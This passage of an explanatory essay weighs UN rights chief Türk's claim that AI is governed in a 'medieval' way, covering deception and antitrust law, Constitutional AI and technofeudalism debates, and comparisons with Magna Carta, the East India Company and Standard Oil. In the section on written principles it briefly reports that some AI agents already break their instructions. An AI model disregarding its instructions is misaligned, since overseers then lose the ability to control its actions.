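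But deception law is a poor basis for controlling dangerous AI. Cases depend on what a company promised, so a developer that publishes detailed safety commitments gives investigators more to use against it than one that publishes nothing. Laws like California's reduce this problem by making large developers publish a framework. The FTC's inquiry had produced no finding against either company by early December. The FTC's independence is also doubtful, since Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and a company in a dispute with the White House has reason to wonder whether an investigation is meant to protect consumers.

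Private lawsuits have had larger effects. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, after a judge ruled that it had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. The same judge found that training a model on books could be lawful. The settlement compensated authors for how Anthropic had obtained their books, but did not limit what the company could build with them.

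Türk's claim of "virtually no" accountability is therefore an exaggeration, at least in Europe and America. He is more accurate about checks, meaning powers to stop a decision in advance. The AI Office has such a power for the EU market, China's regulator has one for services to the Chinese public, and the US government showed with Fable 5 that it can act when it wants to. But nobody outside a company appears to have a regular power to stop it from training a model. Participation is even weaker, because no developer has to read the more than 1,500 written submissions that the UN consultations attracted.

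Governments can also weaken companies' own limits on AI use. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. A developer that refuses on principle to let its model help with surveillance could lose its government contracts, which is close to the opposite of the human rights due diligence Türk asks for.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

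Antitrust law may restrict agreements between AI developers to slow down. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the leaders' public support for a slower pace amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

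American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products is a classic example. For customers, a joint pause in AI resembles oil companies agreeing to pump less oil. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society that forbade its members to compete on price because, it argued, cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that Congress, not competitors, should decide whether competition is good for safety.

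The subscribers still have to prove that an agreement existed. Several chief executives have separately said in public that AI should slow down, but that doesn't necessarily mean they promised each other anything, and courts don't infer a conspiracy merely because competitors behave alike. The companies also kept releasing new models that autumn, which makes a secret slowdown harder to believe. Even if the suit fails, it could discourage cooperation, because lawyers will advise companies to avoid conversations that might look like evidence in a later suit.

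A company may slow down alone, but it then loses customers and investors to its rivals. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, because American courts protect such lobbying as free speech. Only governments can therefore set the pace of AI without legal complications, and none has passed a law to do so. An exemption from antitrust law would let companies act together sooner, but they could also use their safety meetings to divide markets or keep prices high. Türk would be unlikely to welcome an arrangement in which "a select few" decided in private how fast everyone else got AI. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

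### Objections to common rules

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to take control of AI. Part of the argument is about democracy, and it applies Türk's complaint to global regulators. American voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly, but nobody can vote out a UN agency, and many of the governments that would write its rules did not win free elections. China already requires chatbots to follow its political line, and a global regulator in which it had a large say might impose censorship in the name of safety.

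The administration also argues that caution can harm people. A treaty that delayed AI by two years might delay a cancer treatment by as long, and patients would die in the meantime. If some countries signed and then cheated, the honest ones would fall behind in a technology with military uses. Chips are easier to count than algorithms, but rival countries would be reluctant to let each other's inspectors into their most secret data centres.

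Türk disputes that safety and innovation conflict. In July he compared AI with medicines, which can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and argued that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of safety rules. He is right that rules can increase demand for a product. But strict approval also delays useful drugs, and few people would want to wait that long for a chatbot, so the comparison also weakens his argument.

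Common rules need not cover everything. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but still agreed to limit nuclear weapons, without adopting a common policy on speech or trade. An international ban on AI that helps people make biological weapons would leave each country free to regulate chatbots as it wished. As for democracy, officials in Washington who make decisions about a model used worldwide are accountable at best to American voters, while people in Kenya or Brazil have no vote.

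Another objection is that regulation protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $50 million. The large company can absorb the cost and may be glad to see its smaller competitors struggle. Vice-President JD Vance made a version of this argument in Paris in 2025, when he warned governments to be suspicious of established companies that ask for safety rules.

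After the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors, according to *Privacy and Market Concentration* by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg. Websites tended to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook gained most. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

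Lawmakers can reduce this risk by exempting small companies. The American state laws put most of their duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and in July the EU reduced the paperwork for more medium-sized companies. Such exemptions protect start-ups while they are small, but they do not reduce the power of companies that are already large. Türk thinks the greater danger is doing nothing. Delay benefits only the "massive tech companies, their owners and enablers", he said in September, as Raja (2026) reported in *UN*. But some rules would benefit those companies too. A law requiring a government licence to train any large model could be very good for the few companies that already had one.

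Some critics accept regulation but want it to stay national. Countries disagree about privacy, speech and acceptable risk, and separate laws let each follow its own values and learn from the others' mistakes. National courts can also enforce a law in a way that no UN body can. A large market's laws can affect companies elsewhere. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to American developers that sell in Europe, and many may find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere.

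National rules work best for harms that occur where a product is sold. They work less well for controlling the pace of AI development, because a country that slows its own developers may just move the work abroad. They also do little for countries so small that a company would not mind leaving them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that AI capability remains concentrated mainly in the United States and China. No other group of countries could therefore set the pace if either of those two refused.

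### Training models on the Universal Declaration

Türk also proposed giving AI models the Universal Declaration of Human Rights "as the task". The General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948, and its 30 articles cover rights such as life, privacy, free expression and education. Models' training data certainly includes it already, because it is one of the most translated documents in the world and is widely available online. But whether a model follows the Declaration depends on which answers the developer rewards later, not on whether the text was in its training data.

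In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described one way to do this in *Constitutional AI*. In the first stage, a model answered difficult requests, criticised each answer using one of a list of written principles, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of answers, and another model judged which better fitted a principle. Thousands of these judgements became the reward signal for further training. Human workers no longer had to label every harmful answer, and outsiders could read the principles.

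The principles Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 drew partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One was to prefer the answer that "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", which closely follows the Declaration's first article. Others came from Apple's terms of service and from rules written at DeepMind. Türk's suggestion is therefore practical, since Anthropic, one of the companies he criticises, tried it three years before he made it. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a much longer document, in which it explains its reasons and which considerations Claude should usually put first.

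It had good reason to add an order of priority, because rights conflict. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to find out whether a politician is hiding a serious illness. Article 19 of the Declaration protects the right to seek information, and Article 12 protects privacy. Article 29 allows the law to limit rights to protect other people's rights, but gives no formula for doing so. Even good courts disagree about how to balance them. In 1999 Germany's constitutional court allowed magazines to print most of a set of photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco's daily life. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had failed to protect her privacy.

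Unlike a court, which hears both sides, gives reasons and can be overruled, Anthropic's original method had the computer pick one principle at random for each comparison. One judgement might favour free expression and the next privacy. The model learned some average of the two, which nobody had chosen. Under the newer method, someone who worked for Anthropic decided the order of priority.

The public could have more say in the principles that companies use to train AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and was about equally good at language and mathematics. But the participants came from one country, and Anthropic's researchers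 still had to combine their suggestions and turn them into text a model could use.

Written principles also do not bind the way a law does. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and some already break them. A developer can rewrite the principles or train a separate model without them for a military customer. The Declaration was meant mainly to restrain governments, and putting it into a model would not restrain the company that owns the model.

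## Whether "medieval" is an accurate comparison

Türk's comparison is about who makes decisions about AI. Kitson reports that he explained "medieval" as meaning that AI is governed "by a select few", with virtually no checks, balances, participation or accountability. In an earlier speech, which ReliefWeb published, he had already asked for decision-making to expand "beyond a select few". People usually call something medieval when they find it backward or cruel, but Türk can't have meant that AI is backward, because he called it "the technology of the future". His comparison is accurate if medieval rulers were few and unrestrained, and if the people who run AI companies are too.

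Some economists and political theorists go further and argue that large technology companies now profit, as feudal lords did, more from rents and private rule than from competing in markets. This thesis, called technofeudalism, is the most developed attempt to take the comparison seriously, but Türk's claim doesn't depend on it.

### Rent, profit and the app store

In this debate, profit is what a business earns by selling something for more than it costs to provide. Rent is what an owner earns by controlling something that others need and can't easily get elsewhere.

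Suppose a small company sells $100,000 of app subscriptions a year and spends $60,000 on staff and computers. If it sold them from a shop with a fixed rent of $10,000, it would keep $30,000. If it sells them through an app store that takes 30% of sales, it pays the store $30,000 and keeps $10,000. If its sales and its spending on staff and computers both doubled, it would keep $70,000 with the shop but only $20,000 with the app store. The app store's owner would collect $60,000, perhaps for very little extra work.

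If checking and delivering the app costs the store $8,000, including a normal return on its investment, only the other $22,000 of its original $30,000 is rent in the economist's sense. A rival store that charged 8% would eliminate that rent, so it lasts only while the seller has no other way to reach customers.

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, makes the same contrast in WIRED's *Welcome to the Age of Technofeudalism* (2024). He likens Apple's 30% cut to the ground rent a feudal lord took. The better parallel is that both the lord and Apple control something people can't do without. Taking a percentage isn't distinctively feudal, since many shopping centres also take a share of their tenants' sales, and many medieval tenants paid a sum fixed by custom.

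Varoufakis also estimates that "cloud rent" drains 35% to 40% of GDP, which looks far too high. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft had combined worldwide revenue of about $1.6 trillion in 2023, or 6% of American GDP, before subtracting costs. He is more persuasive about dependence. People who work through platforms need access to them much as peasants needed a lord's fields, according to The Washington Post's *It's hard to read this book and deny its power* (2024). But the reviewer doubted that capitalism had ended, since it has never been "a rigid formula".

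In *Techno-féodalisme* (2020), the French economist Cédric Durand identifies four sources of the rents: patents and copyrights, infrastructure that a whole supply chain needs, exclusive data, and the ability to expand cheaply when a company's main assets are software and knowledge. He argues that technology companies increasingly invest in controlling other people's production instead of producing more themselves, and he calls this predation.

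In *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?*, Durand (2025) calls the question of whether the Middle Ages are returning "as absurd as it sounds". He quotes the historian Guy Bois, who defined the feudal economy as small-scale individual production plus a levy that lords collected by political force. The first half of the definition doesn't fit digital technology, which connects the work of millions of people. Durand thinks the second half fits better, because customers depend on technology companies and economic and political power are merging.

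Jodi Dean, an American political theorist, puts more weight on political power. In much of medieval Europe, public authority was split among private landholders, who judged and punished the people on their land. Dean sees authority passing into private hands again. *Technofeudalism reviewed by Geert Lovink* (2024) quotes her view that "expropriation, domination, and force" have grown too strong for anyone to keep pretending that workers and employers meet as equals. Microsoft arguably exercised private authority when it cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its services, even if many people would approve of the decision.

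### Morozov's objection and the spending on data centres

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, thinks all of this is ordinary capitalism. The owner of a waterfall can charge a mill for its use without doing any work. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, Morozov asks why Google's parent company raised its research spending from $16.6 billion in 2017 to $27.5 billion in 2020 if Google is such an owner. Google doesn't own the web pages it searches, and another rich company could index them too. Morozov therefore sees Google as a manufacturer of search results, although he accepts that its exclusive data may earn it some rent.

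He later added, by Durand's account, that four technology companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and were fighting price wars. Spending has since more than doubled. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. They had made about a quarter of their all-time capital investment in nine months.

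These companies spend heavily and are not idle landlords, but Durand points out that feudal lords also competed, through castles, wars and lavish parties. The spending shows that the companies are competing, but not what they hope to win. One may build data centres to serve its customers better, and another to become the supplier that customers can't leave.

Prices are better evidence, but they support different conclusions about AI models and chips. The price of a given quality of AI output has fallen steeply, which suggests that developers earn little lasting rent from any one model. In chips, by contrast, Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year was about four times the direct cost of what it sold. Part of that margin is a return on years of research, but part of it exists because buyers have few alternatives.

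Cloud services have features of both. In October 2026 the Chinese news site Sina reported that customers had booked the big cloud companies' capacity into 2028, while some of those companies were spending more cash than they took in. Cloud companies can charge extra while capacity is short, but those that spend more cash than they take in are not yet living off rent. For this to be technofeudalism, prices would have to stay high after supply catches up, and it is too early to know whether they will.

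Durand's main evidence is economy-wide. Net private investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and had not recovered by 2024, and he reports a long decline in productivity growth. He argues that payments to technology companies leave other businesses with less to invest. But the timing could equally suggest that the financial crisis caused the fall in investment, and Durand acknowledges that inequality, finance and government policy also matter. American productivity grew unusually fast from about 1995 to 2004, while the internet was spreading. His figures stop before most of the spending on AI data centres, which in 2026 amounted to more than 2% of American GDP.

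Morozov also objects that technofeudalism assumes weak governments, whereas American military spending and diplomacy helped to build Silicon Valley. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) describes two readings of the technology billionaires' presence at President Trump's inauguration: they had captured the government, or they had come to pay it tribute. The second reading gained some support in 2026, when Trump's government held up the release of an Anthropic model and opened an investigation into Anthropic and OpenAI.

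The disagreement is partly about words. Durand called Morozov's critique "salutary" in an earlier reply, *Scouting Capital's Frontiers*. According to New Left Review's *Same As It Ever Was*, Dean maintained that the feudal analogy helps people notice that capitalism may be turning into something else. American Affairs' *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a review of three books, remarks that it is easier to agree on the features of decline than on what to call it. On AI, Morozov has the better case so far. AI companies earn rents at some points in the supply chain, but they invest and compete too hard for rent to describe the whole business well.

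### Who could restrain a medieval ruler

Medieval kings usually had to bargain, because they needed nobles to supply soldiers and towns to lend money, and the Church could turn their subjects against them. In 1174 Henry II of England let monks whip him at the tomb of Thomas Becket, the archbishop whom his knights had murdered. In 1188 the king of León, in what is now Spain, summoned townsmen as well as nobles and bishops to his court. Such assemblies, often called estates or parliaments, later used their power over taxes to win concessions. Many towns bought charters that let them run their own courts and choose their own officials.

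Magna Carta, the charter that rebel barons forced on King John of England in June 1215, shows how far such limits could go. It promised the Church free elections and granted its liberties to "all the free men of our kingdom", in the text published by The Magna Carta Project. Its enforcement clause, now numbered 61, worked as follows:

1. The barons chose 25 of their number to watch over the charter.
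2. Anyone with a complaint that the king or his officials had broken it could take the matter to four of the 25, who would ask the king to put it right.
3. The king had 40 days to do so.
4. If he failed, the four referred the case to all 25, who decided by majority if they disagreed.
5. The 25 could then seize the king's castles, lands and possessions, with the help of "the community of the whole realm", until they were satisfied. They could not harm the king, the queen or their children.

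In Türk's terms, this clause provided accountability and a balance of power, and it let at least some of the king's subjects participate. No AI company has given outsiders anything comparable. Anthropic's trustees can choose most of its directors, but its customers can't bring complaints to them and enforce those complaints by seizing company property.

The clause also worked very badly. It amounted to a legal procedure for civil war, and no king would willingly submit to it. John asked Pope Innocent III for help, and in August, about ten weeks after the barons had won the charter, the pope declared it void. The Church restrained kings on other occasions, but here it freed John from the strongest restraint on him. War followed, and John died in 1216. His young son's government reissued the charter without clause 61, which the *Full-text translation of the 1215 edition of Magna Carta* marks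 as one of several clauses missing from every later version.

The charter's protections also left out much of the population. Perhaps half of England's peasants were unfree, and they had no part in choosing the 25 barons. Government by a select few without participation would have been an accurate description of their situation. Medieval checks mostly let one powerful group restrain another, and the same is true of AI today. Investors, rival companies and the American government can all put pressure on OpenAI, but a person whose job application an AI system rejects has very little power over it.

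Kings who ruled after the Middle Ages would have been a better example of rule without checks, if that is what Türk meant. Medieval French kings repeatedly called an assembly, the Estates-General, but it did not meet between 1614 and 1789. Louis XIV reigned for 72 of those years.

### Historians' doubts about "feudalism"

Many historians of the Middle Ages have stopped using the word "feudalism", which nobody used at the time. *The Tyranny of a Construct* (Brown, 1974) traces the idea to sixteenth- and seventeenth-century scholars who used the rules in a twelfth-century Italian law book about fiefs (lands held in return for service) to interpret records from elsewhere in Europe. Eighteenth-century writers turned the result into a general system. Brown quotes the legal historian Frederic Maitland, who joked in the 1880s that England's feudal system had reached its most perfect development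 "about the middle of the last century", meaning the eighteenth.

Brown objects to the word "feudalism" both because of its late origin and because historians define it in contradictory ways, some as a military arrangement among nobles, others as the exploitation of peasants or the collapse of central government. Worse, she argues, the model has led them to neglect evidence that doesn't fit it. Her example is a paper the historian Thomas Bisson presented in 1973 on associations that kept the peace in southern France and Spain. A colleague responded by asking how scholars could have overlooked so much evidence for so long. Brown wanted students to learn about communes, guilds, leagues and strong monarchies as well as lords and their dependants.

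Susan Reynolds took the criticism further in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994). She examined records from England, France, Germany and Italy and concluded that "fief" and "vassal" had no precise legal meaning until professional lawyers gave them one in the twelfth century. She argued that inherited family land, local communities and royal authority mattered more than historians had assumed. A review in the Medieval Sourcebook calls the book "vigorously argued anti-Ganshof", after François-Louis Ganshof, the Belgian historian whose definition of feudalism generations of students learned.

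Most medievalists accepted much of this. "Feudalism" became an "F-word" at some of their conferences, according to a survey quoted in Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*. Brown (2022), in *Feudalism*, cautiously predicts that the concept will soon disappear. But some historians, particularly in Germany, think Reynolds went too far. Lords did dominate many peasants, and some medieval disputes make little sense without the bond between lord and vassal.

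The criticism applies more to the technofeudalists than to Türk, because he said "mediaeval" and never mentioned fiefs or vassals. Marxist writers can also reply that they mean a way of extracting wealth from peasants, which existed whatever people called it. But Türk's phrase has a related problem, because there was no single "mediaeval way" of governing. The Middle Ages lasted about a thousand years and included Italian city republics, powerful English kings and French lords who largely ignored their kings. His phrase works much better as shorthand for a lord's power over unfree peasants than as a description of medieval government.

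### Lords and AI companies compared

Land and AI chips both give their owners power over people who need them and have none. But land lasts and nobody can make much more of it, while chips go out of date within years and factories keep producing more, so chip owners have to keep buying to maintain their share. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If it bought no more chips for two years and the world's stock tripled each year, as it roughly did in 2025, Google's share would fall below 3%.

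A lord's mill is a closer match for a data centre. It was expensive and useful, and many lords made their tenants grind grain there and kept part of the grain or flour. In the 1330s the abbot of St Albans confiscated the townspeople's hand mills and paved a floor with them, and rebels dug them up in 1381. Open-weight models resemble those hand mills because they let a business with suitable chips avoid OpenAI's charges, although so far no AI company has been able to confiscate them.

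A medieval villein, or unfree peasant, inherited the obligation to give a lord labour and payments, and often needed permission to leave the manor or marry off a daughter. A company's customer agrees to a contract and owes money for a service, and the customer's children don't inherit the obligation. Dependence on a supplier can still be severe, as it is for a firm that has built all its software on one cloud, but it doesn't extend to its employees' lives outside work.

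Founders' control of technology companies resembles medieval inheritance more than one might expect. Facebook's 2012 prospectus warned investors that if Mark Zuckerberg still controlled the company when he died, control could pass to a successor he had chosen. Medieval heirs had to pay to inherit, and Magna Carta capped the payment at £100 for an earl's or baron's heir. Zuckerberg's extra votes carry no duty like the military service a baron owed the king for his land. Inherited votes are not universal in the industry, however. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling shareholder, and Anthropic's special share disappears once too few founders remain.

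**Private courts and terms of service.** The closest similarity between manor courts and technology companies' enforcement of their terms of service is that the same party makes the rules and applies them. A lord's steward presided over the manor court, and the lord kept the fines. A technology company writes its terms of service, decides who has broken them and closes the offender's account. Many American companies also make customers take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

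Villagers had a larger role in the manor court than users have in most decisions about their accounts. Tenants served as jurors and declared what the local custom was, and a lord who ignored custom could expect resistance. A company can usually rewrite its terms at any time. On the other hand, its worst penalty is normally to stop serving a customer, and laws limit what it can do. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires a social media company that suspends someone to give reasons, and lets the user challenge the decision before an independent body.

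### Freedom to leave

The comparison is weakest for ordinary users. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can open an account with a competitor in minutes, whereas a villein, who was bound to his lord's manor, risked capture if he ran away. In many places he became free if he lived in a chartered town for a year and a day. After the Black Death killed perhaps half the population, English landowners were so short of workers that Parliament capped wages in 1351 and punished labourers who left their employers early. Companies don't need such measures against their customers, and the measures would be illegal anyway.

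Businesses that rent cloud computing find it much harder to leave their provider, and very few British customers switch. From 12 January 2027, the European Union's Data Act will ban providers from charging customers for switching, but customers will still face the cost of rewriting their software.

Other people affected by AI have no contract to cancel. A job applicant doesn't choose the system that screens applications, and a patient doesn't choose the hospital's cloud provider. The Palestinians whose intercepted calls were stored on Microsoft's servers were never its customers. Freedom to leave is a good answer to Türk's concern about the users of AI, but not to his concern about people on whom others use it.

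### The state above the companies

An AI company has no army, and American courts and agencies can force it to obey. Some medieval lords, especially in tenth- and eleventh-century France, had their own castles and soldiers and largely ignored the king. That is a large difference, but lords in England were more like today's companies, because strong kings there could confiscate an earl's lands.

The difference also depends on where someone lives. Even Morozov, who defends the importance of states, says that American firms have "all but colonized" some weaker European and Latin American countries. For people there, the state that governs these companies is largely a foreign one.

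### Closer historical comparisons

The English East India Company fits this international side of the problem better than any medieval lord does. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. From 1765 it collected taxes in Bengal, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000. Its shareholders in Britain elected its directors, but the millions of Indians it governed had no vote. Parliament put the company's political decisions under a government board in 1784, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

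The comparison with the East India Company is useful because the company and the British state strengthened each other, as American technology companies and the US government sometimes do. It also gives reason for caution about remedies, because Indians remained under foreign rule when the British government took over from the company. But the comparison fails on force and legal privilege, because OpenAI can't tax a province or besiege a city, and no government has given it a monopoly.

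American railways and oil companies of the late nineteenth century are a closer match for the business of AI. Railways needed enormous investment, and a farmer with only one line nearby had to pay what it charged. Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880, helped by secret railway discounts that smaller refiners didn't get. In 1882 its owners put their shares into a trust run by nine men, including John D. Rockefeller. Large buyers of AI chips probably get discounts too, though nobody has shown that these are secret favours like Standard Oil's.

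No hyperscaler has as large a share of its market as Standard Oil had. ASML's position as the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines is more extreme, but it came from solving a very hard engineering problem. Defenders of monopoly see such cases as normal. The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large profits pay for research and that monopolists eventually grow complacent and fall. Varoufakis calls this argument a "fantasy" in UnHerd's *Big Tech Are the New Soviets* (2025). Standard Oil's history offers some support for both views. Its share had dropped to about two-thirds by the time the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, but it had dominated the industry for some 30 years.

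This comparison also suggests remedies that "medieval" does not. Congress required railway rates to be reasonable in 1887, but the law lacked real force until 1906, when Congress let a federal commission set maximum rates. Lawmakers could similarly require cloud companies to offer all customers equal terms, though effective rules might again take years. Such rules also would not stop a company from selling a dangerous model to everyone at a fair price.

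The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offers the most exact comparison for the four things that Türk says are missing. In *Private Government* (2017), she argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. A government is private when those who must obey have no say in it and no right to hold the rulers to account. Her main example is the workplace. American employers can often dismiss staff for what they say or do in their free time, and most employees have no vote on the rules.

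Anderson's idea requires no claim about the Middle Ages, and it allows for a state that limits private rulers. She argues that a dictatorship remains a dictatorship even if its citizens may emigrate, although the chance to leave restrains it. By her definition, AI companies govern their employees in the ordinary way. They govern customers only loosely, since a customer can ignore most of a company's wishes, and they affect many other people without giving them orders. Türk's complaint covers all three groups, so "private government" describes only part of it.

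Her remedies would need adapting for the same reason. She recommends giving workers a voice in how companies are run, as Germany does by letting employees elect up to half of the supervisory board in large firms. A company can list its employees and hold an election among them, but nobody has a list of everyone an AI model affects. Even a vote among a billion users would leave out the job applicants and patients who never chose to use the model.
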